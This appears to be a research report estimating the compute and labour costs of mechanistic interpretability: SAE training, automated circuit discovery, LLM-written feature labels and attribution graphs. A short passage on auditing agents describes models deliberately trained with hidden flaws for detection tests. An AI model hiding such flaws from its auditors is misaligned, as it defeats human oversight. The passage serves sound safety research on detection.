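So training the SAEs would take about 170 times as much compute as pretraining the model, or 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Running the model to produce the activations would add only 0.3% of pretraining compute, if one pass through the text supplied the activations for all the SAEs.

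Changing one input at a time has these effects:

| Input | Assumed value | Ratio if ten times smaller | Ratio if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 1 billion | 17 | 1,700 |
| SAE tokens | 100 billion | 17 | 1,700 |
| Width | 10,000 | 1,700 | 17 |
| Pretraining tokens | 10 trillion | 1,700 | 17 |
| Layers | 100 | 170 | 170 |

No single tenfold change brings the ratio down to 1. The width row is misleading, though, because it holds the number of features constant. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error, which would offset some of the apparent saving.

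The number of tokens should also change with the number of features. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the number of tokens it needs is proportional to the number of features. The example uses 100 tokens per feature, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about 100 times during training. At that ratio, reducing the number of features tenfold also reduces the number of tokens tenfold, so compute falls a hundredfold. The SAEs then match pretraining compute at about 77 million features per layer, and the claim is false for any smaller number.

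But 100 tokens per feature may be too few. OpenAI's largest SAE on GPT-4 trained on 2,500 tokens per feature and was still improving. At that ratio, training SAEs with only 15 million features per layer takes as much compute as pretraining. A billion features per layer would take about 4,200 times as much compute as pretraining.

### How many features might there be?

Nobody has counted the features in a large language model. Readers of the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* offered three rough guesses for a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of about 8,200.

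One reader suggested that the dictionary should have about as many parameters as the model, which gives roughly 8.5 million features. The same reader noted that the number of things a model can store seems proportional to the square of its width, which gives 67 million features. Another guess started from the roughly 6 billion bits of information that such a model might have memorised, which gives 500 million features at 12 bits each.

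Applied to each layer of the reference model, the guesses give very different ratios:

| Basis of the guess | Features per layer | Ratio at 100 tokens per feature | Ratio at 2,500 tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters divided by width | 12 million | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Width squared | 100 million | 1.7 | 42 |
| Memorised information | 860 million | 120 | 3,100 |

Templeton and colleagues' claim is true under the two larger guesses but not the smallest. Even the smallest guess would be too high if it is for the whole model rather than a single layer.

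The billion-feature example is also doubtful. A billion features at each of 100 layers makes 100 billion dictionary entries for a model with 120 billion parameters. About one parameter per entry seems too few for every entry to be a separate feature. Either the layers have far fewer than a billion features each, or most entries are the same features carried by the residual stream from one layer to the next.

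### One San Francisco feature or eleven?

These calculations assume that a model has a definite number of features to find, which may be false. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific than the original. Researchers call this feature splitting. A larger dictionary might split San Francisco further, and the training method doesn't determine where the splitting should stop. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that researchers choose the size of a dictionary without knowing how many features the model has.

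A related problem, absorption, makes general features miss some of the cases they should cover. Suppose a model represents both "US state" and "Texas". Training penalises active features, so the SAE can lower its loss by encoding the fact that Texas is a state in the Texas feature. The state feature then doesn't activate on Texas, and a researcher who assumes it detects every state will be wrong.

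*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that absorption and splitting follow from the SAE training objective. For example, in an optimal dictionary no feature turns on only while another is active, which rules out the natural arrangement where "Texas" turns on only alongside "US state". The objective can even cause endless splitting, so such splitting needn't mean that the model has endlessly fine concepts. Real SAEs satisfied Dorrell's conditions on their training data, but violated them more as the data became less similar to it.

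According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same SAE twice on the same model and data can produce different concepts, though dictionaries have been fairly stable in some settings. The paper also describes dictionaries with pairs of features that point in opposite directions, which might count as two features or as two ends of one. If each run finds a partly different set of features, a team that wants all of them has to pay for several runs without knowing when to stop.

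*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest Sonnet dictionary with those listed for the largest, where only seven had a counterpart. A reader objected that Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive, and bet that a proper search would find some of the missing features. Without such a search, the tally is weak evidence that the largest dictionary lacks them.

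Even so, the missing London boroughs are a real gap. The largest dictionary also had a group of earthquake features with no equivalent in the smallest one, so at least some of the growth came from new concepts. A team could avoid having to define "every feature" by aiming for a feature for each concept that appears at least once in, say, 100 million tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes about 100 million live features per layer. At 100 tokens per feature, the SAEs would need 1.7 times pretraining compute for an even chance of capturing the rarest of these concepts.

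### Error that larger dictionaries may not remove

The floor in Gao and colleagues' scaling law suggests that finding every feature might still not account for all of a model's activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what SAEs leave out, using the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries.

The researchers tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activations with a linear map, which can only add up weighted copies of its inputs. If the error consists of features the SAE hasn't learned yet, a linear map should predict much of it. They called the part the map couldn't predict "nonlinear error".

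In one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same as long as the number of active features didn't change. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, but Gemma Scope has too few SAEs there to establish a clear trend.

To check whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear part did only modestly worse, leaving 59% of the variation unexplained compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. But the nonlinear part affects the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so researchers can't dismiss it as harmless noise.

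A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear part, but then each activation takes more features to explain. If these trends continue, even using 170 times as much compute as pretraining would leave part of each middle layer unexplained.

Single-layer dictionaries may also be unable to find some features. Templeton and colleagues suspect that large models spread many features across several layers. An SAE on the residual stream can combine contributions from earlier layers, but not from later ones.

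### Cheaper ways to train dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues didn't think anyone would spend more on finding the features than on training the model. They called for much more efficient algorithms and suggested a mixture of experts as one way to train large dictionaries with less compute.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. Their Switch SAE consists of many small SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. With 128 experts, each activation passes through only 1/128 of the dictionary. The Switch SAE therefore avoids computing every feature, which was the one large step that OpenAI's GPU code couldn't skip.

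Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. The largest reduction in compute was 128-fold per activation, but the Switch SAE then only matched the quality of an older design, the ReLU SAE. With equal numbers of features, Switch SAEs did slightly worse than TopK SAEs, partly because different experts learned the same features. Up to 10% of the features in Switch SAEs were near-duplicates, compared with none in TopK SAEs. The gap in quality narrowed as the SAEs grew.

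A tenfold saving would lower the ratio for a billion features per layer from 170 to 17. OpenAI's GPU code could cut compute by a further factor of up to six, which would bring the ratio to about 3. These savings come from different steps, but nobody has shown that both hold in full for a billion features. Mudide and colleagues' largest experiments were far smaller than that, and GPT-2 small has a width of only 768. Their method also worked less well on the outputs of MLP and attention layers than on the residual stream.

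Sharing features between layers saves human labor but little compute. A crosscoder, one of the multi-layer methods that Barez and colleagues survey, learns a single set of features for many layers at once, but it needs separate weights to read and write each feature at every layer. A crosscoder with a billion features across 100 layers has as many weights as 100 separate SAEs of the same size, and takes about as much compute to train. People do, however, have to interpret only one set of features instead of 100 overlapping ones. To save compute, a team could train SAEs at every tenth layer, which would lower the ratio from 170 to 17 but miss any feature that appears and disappears in between.

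Researchers who know what they are looking for can save much more compute. A virology concept might appear once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of virology papers. If the rule of thumb holds for specialised text, an SAE trained on those papers would need only about 100,000 live features to have an even chance of capturing the concept. At 100 tokens per feature, covering all 100 layers would take about two millionths of pretraining compute.

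On Gemma 2B, specialised SAEs had an eighth as many features as a general-purpose one and were trained on 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks. The SAEs that learned only what the general-purpose dictionary had missed found features that are much rarer in ordinary web text, but they were slightly worse than other specialised SAEs at preserving the model's predictions. Templeton and colleagues emphasise that dictionary learning can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, an advantage that specialised SAEs give up.

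### Do wider dictionaries keep finding new features?

A larger dictionary is only worth the extra compute if the added entries represent something new. Engels and colleagues cite a comparison of SAEs of different sizes in which the larger ones contained both new features and more detailed versions of features in the smaller ones.

*Med-SegLens* (2026) tested dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, using a model that marks out regions in medical images. The smallest dictionary produced broad features that mixed several things together. The largest split features into fragments and had far more dead features, so the middle size gave the best balance. This shows that enlarging a dictionary can stop helping, but 32 times the reference model's width is only 320,000 features, and the best size for a large language model could be much higher.

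Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain how a dictionary could keep growing while finding few new features. They treat training as dividing a fixed number of entries among the features in the data. If every feature is a single direction, each needs one entry, and a dictionary with N entries finds the N most common features. This matches the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet.

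However, some features may have more than one dimension. If a model arranges related values around a circle, an SAE can cover the circle with a few entries or with dozens, each responding to a smaller arc. Each added entry reduces the error a little. If the circular feature occurs often enough, adding another entry for it can lower the loss more than adding one for a rare feature that the dictionary lacks.

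Whether this happens depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on a multi-dimensional feature with n dictionary entries is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the common multi-dimensional features take up a growing share of the dictionary as it grows. In a simulation with one such feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. At that ratio, about 33 entries per feature, finding a billion features in each layer of the reference model would take about 5,600 times its pretraining compute.

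Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody has measured either rate in a language model. Their experiments on artificial data gave mixed results. On some shapes, the SAEs kept improving even with thousands of entries. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be closer to how real features behave, the improvement soon stopped, so putting more entries on the same shape would have helped little.

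## How much human work do automated tools remove?

Even a dictionary containing every feature would be only a list of unlabelled directions. To explain a behaviour, researchers have to find the components it depends on, label what each one represents, and establish what they compute together. Automated tools now do much of the finding and can write a first draft of every label, but they have done much less to establish what the components compute together.

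### Searching for connections

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate the kind of patching experiments that Wang's team had run by hand for IOI. ACDC treats a model as a network of components connected by edges. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

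A researcher supplies prompts that elicit the behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold. The program then works backwards from the output:

1. Take one edge into a component and replace the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted prompt.
2. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between its new predictions and those of the full model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
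3. If the divergence has risen by less than the threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to an earlier component.

ACDC does well on some behaviours that people had already explained. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. For this greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges. Researchers had already found all of them by hand, and they included all five component types in the known circuit. The search that recovered nine of the IOI heads took 8 minutes on one A100 graphics card, though it used only 50 prompts from a single template and did not separate queries, keys and values. Some larger searches took several hours.

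Those nine heads leave out 17 of the 26 in the manual circuit, including the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered the negative heads, but it produced a circuit with 443 edges and many heads that Wang's team had not documented. A researcher who didn't already know the manual circuit would have had no obvious reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

The choice of replacement activations matters even more. One test used a small transformer compiled from a program that reverses lists, so the correct circuit was known. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separating the circuit's edges from the rest, ACDC scored 0.20 when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts and 1.00 when it replaced them with zeros. On a task in which a model completes Python documentation, however, zeros gave far worse results than corrupted prompts.

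Researchers therefore still have to choose the behaviour, write both sets of prompts, and decide what counts as a small change. If an automated search had used the averages that first misled the IOI team, it would probably have produced the same error in less time.

### Replacing thousands of runs with three

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all the edges at once. Their method, edge attribution patching, runs the model on the normal prompt and the corrupted one, then does a single backward pass to get the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. For each edge:

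change in score ≈ (corrupted activation − normal activation) · gradient

Suppose raising an activation by 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.5, and the activation is 2 higher on the corrupted prompt. Then patching it is estimated to lower the logit difference by 1. The program ranks the edges by the size of this estimate and keeps the top ones.

Two forward passes and a backward pass take about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, while 32,000 forward passes take 64,000, or 8,000 times as much. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of edges, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Syed and colleagues say that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of components, which appears to be a mistake.

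The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations, which is often wrong. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Their method was still better overall than ACDC at identifying the edges of the three circuits that people had found by hand. They recommend using it to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

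Bhaskar and colleagues judged circuits by how well they reproduce the model's predictions, and reached a less favourable result. Their own method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a dial that blends its normal and corrupted activations. Training turns the dials to preserve the model's predictions while closing as many edges as possible. The team compared the three methods on a version of IOI with 30 templates, using one H100 graphics card and keeping about 3.4% of the edges each time:

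| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so the circuits from both older methods did worse than chance. A method can evidently rank many of the right edges highly and still miss something the behaviour needs. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method and may favour it, but the gap is large.

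Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges and is more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. The researchers used 32 H100s to find a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". The circuit answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. But when they tried to interpret it, they examined only a small region and reached only a conjecture. They write that circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges even after heavy pruning, and that interpreting them fully "remains challenging".

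### What later comparisons found

These studies used different tasks and measures, which made the methods hard to rank. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tested the methods on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, performed best on average. It calculates the gradient at several points between the corrupted and normal inputs, usually five, which reduces the error from the straight-line assumption. Mueller and colleagues scored each method by the gap between its circuits' performance and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, with 0 being perfect. The version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs scored 0.04 or less on IOI in all four models, where random circuits scored around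 0.7. On the harder science questions it scored 0.22 in Llama, so the tools are less reliable on a task that nobody has already analyzed by hand.

Exact patching of every edge took too long on the larger models, and it wasn't always the most accurate method. On a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, it did worse than random guessing at identifying the right edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because it was too slow to run on more than a few examples. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, so it can miss what happens when several change together.

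Some newer methods avoid interventions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which records a model's activations and predicts each later component from a weighted sum of earlier ones. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the connections whose weights remain form the circuit. On 17 test cases with known circuits, most of them very small, CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds, compared with 33.7 for edge attribution patching and 49.1 for EAP-IG. It averaged 3.2 wrong or missing edges per case, about the same as EAP-IG's 3.0.

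When the computation already takes only minutes, speeding it up further hardly reduces the total work. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues looked for SAE features that a classifier was using to infer a person's profession from their gender. On Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and an older method took 908, excluding the time people spent interpreting the results. The researchers had to identify the gender-related features by hand, and the CircuitLasso run ended with 59 selected features. At one minute per feature, reading those would take about an hour, several times the 13 minutes that CircuitLasso saved.

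CircuitLasso can also create new work, because it may link features whose activations are correlated but not causally related. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues attribute the link to sentences that contain both. They noticed the problem by reading the features' labels, which the search doesn't provide. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a non-transformer language model, calls this lack of interpretations the major downside of automated circuit discovery.

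### Labels written by language models

Language models can write the labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the usual procedure in 2023. One model reads passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another model sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A description such as "names of US states" scores well if the neuron fires on those names and almost nowhere else.

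The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. Descriptions by human contractors also scored poorly, so polysemantic neurons probably caused much of the difficulty. SAE features are usually easier to describe.

Predicting an activation for every token is expensive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed cheaper tests in which a model only has to say whether a description fits a passage. In *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), the group estimated the price of labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2. Dividing by the number of features gives a price for each, and multiplying by a billion gives the price for the hypothetical dictionary with a billion features in one layer:

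| Procedure | 1.5 million features | One feature | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests, Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | $0.0009 | $0.9 million |
| New tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | $0.006 | $5.7 million |
| Older scoring method, Claude | $200,000 | $0.13 | $133 million |

These are 2024 prices, and they hold only if the price per feature stays the same at a larger scale. Labeling the same dictionary by hand, at one minute per feature, would take about 104,000 person-months. So for features of this kind, automation removes almost all the labor of writing a first description.

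Labelling also takes less computation than training the dictionary. Suppose the descriptions and tests for each feature require a model with 70 billion parameters to process 5,000 tokens:

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 5,000 × 10⁹ = 7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 10% of the reference model's training compute. Training the billion-feature SAE for the same layer would take about 17 times as much.

However, most of these labels describe only what activates a feature, and they can score well even if they omit what the feature does to the model's output. They can also miss gaps caused by absorption. For example, if the test passages rarely mention Texas, the label "names of US states" will get a high score even for a feature that never fires on Texas.

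Labeled features may not be the right units for explaining a model. Mueller and colleagues also tested whether methods could find the part of a model that stores a particular intermediate result, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They changed the candidate features and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. In Gemma 2 2B, it did so an average of 48% of the time with SAE features and 56% with ordinary neurons. A method that learned new directions for this purpose reached 79%, but it needs someone to propose in advance which intermediate results the model computes, which is the hardest part of the work to schedule.

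### From labels to a computation

Labels alone don't show how features work together. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses a cross-layer transcoder to trace these interactions through a model. Each transcoder feature reads the input to one MLP layer and helps predict the output of that layer and every later one, so a feature that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times.

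For a single prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features, add back the remaining error, and hold each head's attention pattern fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple multiplication, so a program can calculate all the effects and draw them as an attribution graph. The graph runs from the words of the prompt through the active features to the predicted token, and pruning removes the weaker connections. In the Dallas example, one path leads through the Texas features to Austin.

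A person then reads the graph, groups features with similar roles and tests the result by changing features in the original model. These steps account for the few hours per prompt in Anthropic's first-hand statement. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. If each graph took three hours, whether or not it succeeded, each satisfying explanation would take an average of 12 hours. It would probably take less in practice, since a researcher can abandon a confusing graph early.

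Twelve hours is far less than the months spent on IOI, but the IOI circuit covers a whole family of sentences. The two methods also explain different parts of the model. Wang's team studied the attention heads, while an attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given and describes the computation in the MLP layers.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows what the remaining human work involves. The company trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and applied it to the greater-than task, which researchers had already partly explained in terms of neurons. The transcoder had 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, or 589,824 in total, and was trained on 100 million tokens.

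Because every feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, the 12 layers need 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 sets of output weights. With a width of 768, the computation comes to:

weights: (12 + 78) × 49,152 × 768 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁹

training: 6 × (3.4 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The transcoder has about 27 times as many weights as GPT-2 small. A graphics card that sustained 10¹³ FLOP per second would take a little over two days to train it. It has 90 sets of weights, while separate transcoders for each layer would need only 24. The difference grows with depth, and at 100 layers the counts would be 5,150 and 200. The same calculation isn't possible for Claude, whose size is secret.

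Goodfire built its graph from one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, the program selected the 16 features with the most influence, which left the researchers with up to 160 to inspect. They hand-picked a subset with clear or interesting meanings, then measured how those features affected every possible answer across about 100 versions of the prompt with different years.

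Several features seemed to do exactly what the task requires. One fired just before the larger years in a passage full of dates, even when the date was in Roman numerals. A label based on those passages would probably have described it as detecting later years. But its effect on the output hardly depended on the year in the prompt, and it wrongly promoted 62 as an answer when the starting year was 90. The researchers could not explain this, though they suggest that other features may correct for it. Without the second experiment, a convincing label would have misled them about the feature's role.

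Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. It appeared in the graph because the prompt contained 11, and a graph for a prompt with a different year would presumably contain different features. An explanation of one prompt may therefore cover only part of even this simple task. The team also found features for odd and even numbers in the replication, which it had not expected from the earlier analysis of neurons.

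Goodfire concludes that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure "semi-autonomously". That description seems fair for this experiment. The program generated the candidates, but people selected the features, designed the second test and noticed that its results disagreed with the first test's. Goodfire doesn't say how many hours this took.

### Agents that run the experiments

An AI agent based on a language model could do much of this remaining work. Unlike a fixed search program, it can form a hypothesis, write code to test it, read the result and decide what to try next. All the patching experiments described so far run on a computer, and most finish in minutes.

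Anthropic tested agents on a related task in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). An agent had to find a hidden flaw that Anthropic had trained into a model. It could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its SAE features. The agent identified the underlying flaw in 13% of runs. When a second agent combined the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents used 2025 models, so current ones would probably do better.

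The test measures something narrower than reverse-engineering, because an agent can discover that a model has a flaw without explaining the computation that produces it. The researchers could also grade each report easily because they had planted the flaw themselves. With an ordinary model, someone would have to decide which of the agent's conflicting reports to believe.

The argument that agents will remove the labor limit doesn't depend on this one result. An agent can work on thousands of components in parallel without getting tired. At the pace of the curve detector research, one person would need 500 to 3,000 years to analyze InceptionV1, but that is no longer a serious objection if the number of explanations grows with computing power instead of the number of trained researchers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that automation may be necessary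 to study the large models that people use.

Much of the labor went into work other than finding the explanation. By the estimate for modular addition, an agent that gave Nanda the algorithm on the first day would have saved at most a quarter of the labor, unless it had also done the rest of the work in a way that the other researchers trusted.

Automated tools' results are hard to trust because the field's tests rely heavily on earlier human work. Syed and colleagues point out that a tool's circuit can't be compared with a human one for tasks nobody understands yet, and that the human circuits are imperfect. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the 26 heads that Wang's team found as its reference for IOI. Agents may also have an advantage on such tests because the published answer may be in their training data.

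Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour doesn't require a human reference, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. They also discuss guardrails for automated interpretability and ways to combine it with human analysis.

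How much labor verification takes depends on what people need to know. To estimate the share of wrong explanations, they can check a random sample. If about 10% are wrong, measuring that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes:

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² ≈ 3,460 explanations

At an hour each, this is about 22 person-months, whether the agents have produced a million explanations or a billion. An hour may be optimistic, since studying the curve detectors took at least 100 hours per neuron, but the total grows with model size only if individual explanations become harder to check.

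A sample is much less useful for finding a rare but important mistake. If one explanation in a billion conceals a dangerous behaviour, checking 3,460 at random gives about a 1 in 290,000 chance of finding it. People would have to know where to look or use reliable automated checks. Researchers had such a check for modular addition, but nobody has an equivalent for the features of a large language model.

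## How does cost grow with model size and with the complexity of the behaviour?

The table below compares the four efforts. All the labor figures are estimates, based only partly on first-hand statements about how long the work took.

| | Curve detectors | Modular addition | IOI | Dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | InceptionV1 | One-layer transformer | GPT-2 small | Claude 3 Sonnet |
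| Parameters | About 7 million | 226,688 | 124 million | Secret |
| Behaviour | Detecting curves | Adding two numbers modulo 113 | Choosing a name in one type of sentence | None in particular |
| Components explained | 10 neurons and the earlier ones that feed them | 433 of 512 MLP neurons | 26 of 144 heads | About 12 million live features, few of them studied |
| Coverage | Some orientations missing | All 12,769 inputs | 87% of the logit difference, MLP layers unexplained | At least 65% of the variance at one layer |
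| Standard of explanation | Copy written by hand | Formula checked on every input | Three tests, one of them partly failed | Reconstruction error and a sample of features |
| Labor (person-months) | 6 to 36 | 3.5 to 12 | 5 to 17 | 20 to 88 |
| Compute | Very little, no estimate | 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per training run | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for eight patching sweeps | 9 × 10²² FLOP for a run like OpenAI's on the reference model |

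### What a trend line gives

A simple way to relate labor to model size is to fit a line of the form

log₁₀(person-months) = a + b × log₁₀(parameters)

If the slope b were 1, a model ten times larger would take ten times as much labor. If it were 0, size would make no difference. Least-squares fits to the three circuit analyses give these slopes:

| Estimates used | Slope | Labor for a model ten times larger |
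|---|---|---|
| All low | 0.06 | 15% more |
| All high | 0.06 | 16% more |
| High for modular addition, low for the others | −0.14 | 28% less |
| Low for modular addition, high for the others | 0.26 | 84% more |

Extending the lines in the first two rows to the reference model gives 9 and 37 person-months for one behaviour. The curve detectors took about that much labor in a network 17,000 times smaller. But the true figures may not all lie at the same end of their ranges. If modular addition took 12 person-months and IOI took 5, labor fell as the models grew.

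More precise labor figures wouldn't isolate the effect of model size, because method, year and standard of explanation changed along with it, and three data points can't separate them. The curve research began in 2018, with fewer tools, and went as far as writing a copy of the circuit by hand. If Wang's team had worked in 2018, or had tried to write its 26 heads by hand, the IOI analysis would have taken longer and the line would be steeper.

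Adding the Sonnet dictionaries makes the line rise, but not reliably. If Sonnet were as large as the reference model, the slope could be from 0.01 to 0.25. If we count only that project's two core contributors, who account for 8 to 16 person-months, the range is −0.06 to 0.12, which includes zero.

The dictionaries don't belong on this line anyway. Anthropic trained all three in a single project, and the largest did not need 32 times as many people as the smallest. Most of the output was features that nobody had examined, whereas the labor in the other three cases produced an explanation of a computation.

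Compute is a better measure for dictionaries because a formula links it to model size. A model that is ten times deeper and ten times wider has 1,000 times as many parameters. With the same number of features and tokens, training one SAE on it takes ten times as much compute, training one at every layer takes 100 times as much, and running the model on the text takes 1,000 times as much. Larger models also seem to need more features, so the SAE figures are lower bounds.

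### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Comparisons are more informative when fewer things change. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the usual small-model tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each, for a total of 5,120, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small.

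The team studied multiple-choice exam questions with options labelled A to D. A model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter, and the team examined only the second step. When required to give the letter, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, barely above chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%, so the behaviour can't be studied in the smaller model.

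They first looked for the components that directly raise the score of the correct letter. The final residual stream is the sum of every component's output, so one run per prompt is enough to calculate all these direct contributions. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. At about 100 tokens per prompt, the runs take roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Patching all 5,200 heads and MLP layers one at a time would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

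The team then replaced the outputs of all 45 components with the outputs they produced on a question that had a different correct letter. The model mostly switched to that letter, so these components carry most of the information about which letter to give.

The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it. Each finds the letter by comparing a query with the keys at the four labels, and the team could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance. The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode an item's position in a list. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so part of what the heads use must be specific to the usual letters.

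Nanda, a co-author who was not one of the main contributors, called the project a "many month manual slog". He also wrote that nothing fundamental broke at scale, though the infrastructure was a "massive infra pain". Tom Lieberum did most of the experiments. Matthew Rahtz helped with the analysis later on, and János Kramár extensively redesigned the software for large models. Taking "many months" to mean between four and nine gives:

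low estimate: 4 months × 1 person × 75% of his time + 2 people × 0.5 months = 4 person-months

high estimate: 9 months × 1 person × 100% of his time + 2 people × 3 months + 4 advisers × 0.5 months = 17 person-months

Everything in this estimate except "many months" is an assumption. The estimated range of labor is almost the same as for IOI, though the model is about 560 times larger and the resulting explanation is less complete. Lieberum and colleagues write that most of the circuit before the final components is still undiscovered. They also found that the two components with the largest direct contributions mattered much less when patched, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

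### The same behaviour at several sizes

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits for the same four tasks in Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models that differ in size but share their architecture and training data. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing a pronoun to match a name.

For IOI, the researchers worked out the algorithm in the 160-million-parameter model, then tested the larger models and found that they relied on the same steps, with small differences. For instance, larger models' circuits had duplicate-token heads, but the smallest model's circuit did not. A team that has explained one Pythia model can therefore start on the next with a good hypothesis and mainly has to find out which heads play each role.

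Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. But Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The averages also include circuits from early in training, which the researchers say are generally not meaningful when a model can't yet do the task. It is plausible that circuits grow with model size, but the rate is unknown.

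Another study counted how many heads must be removed to destroy a behaviour. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose heads share keys and values in groups. This design, called grouped-query attention, saves memory and is common in large models. The following numbers of heads had to go before performance fell by 80%:

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
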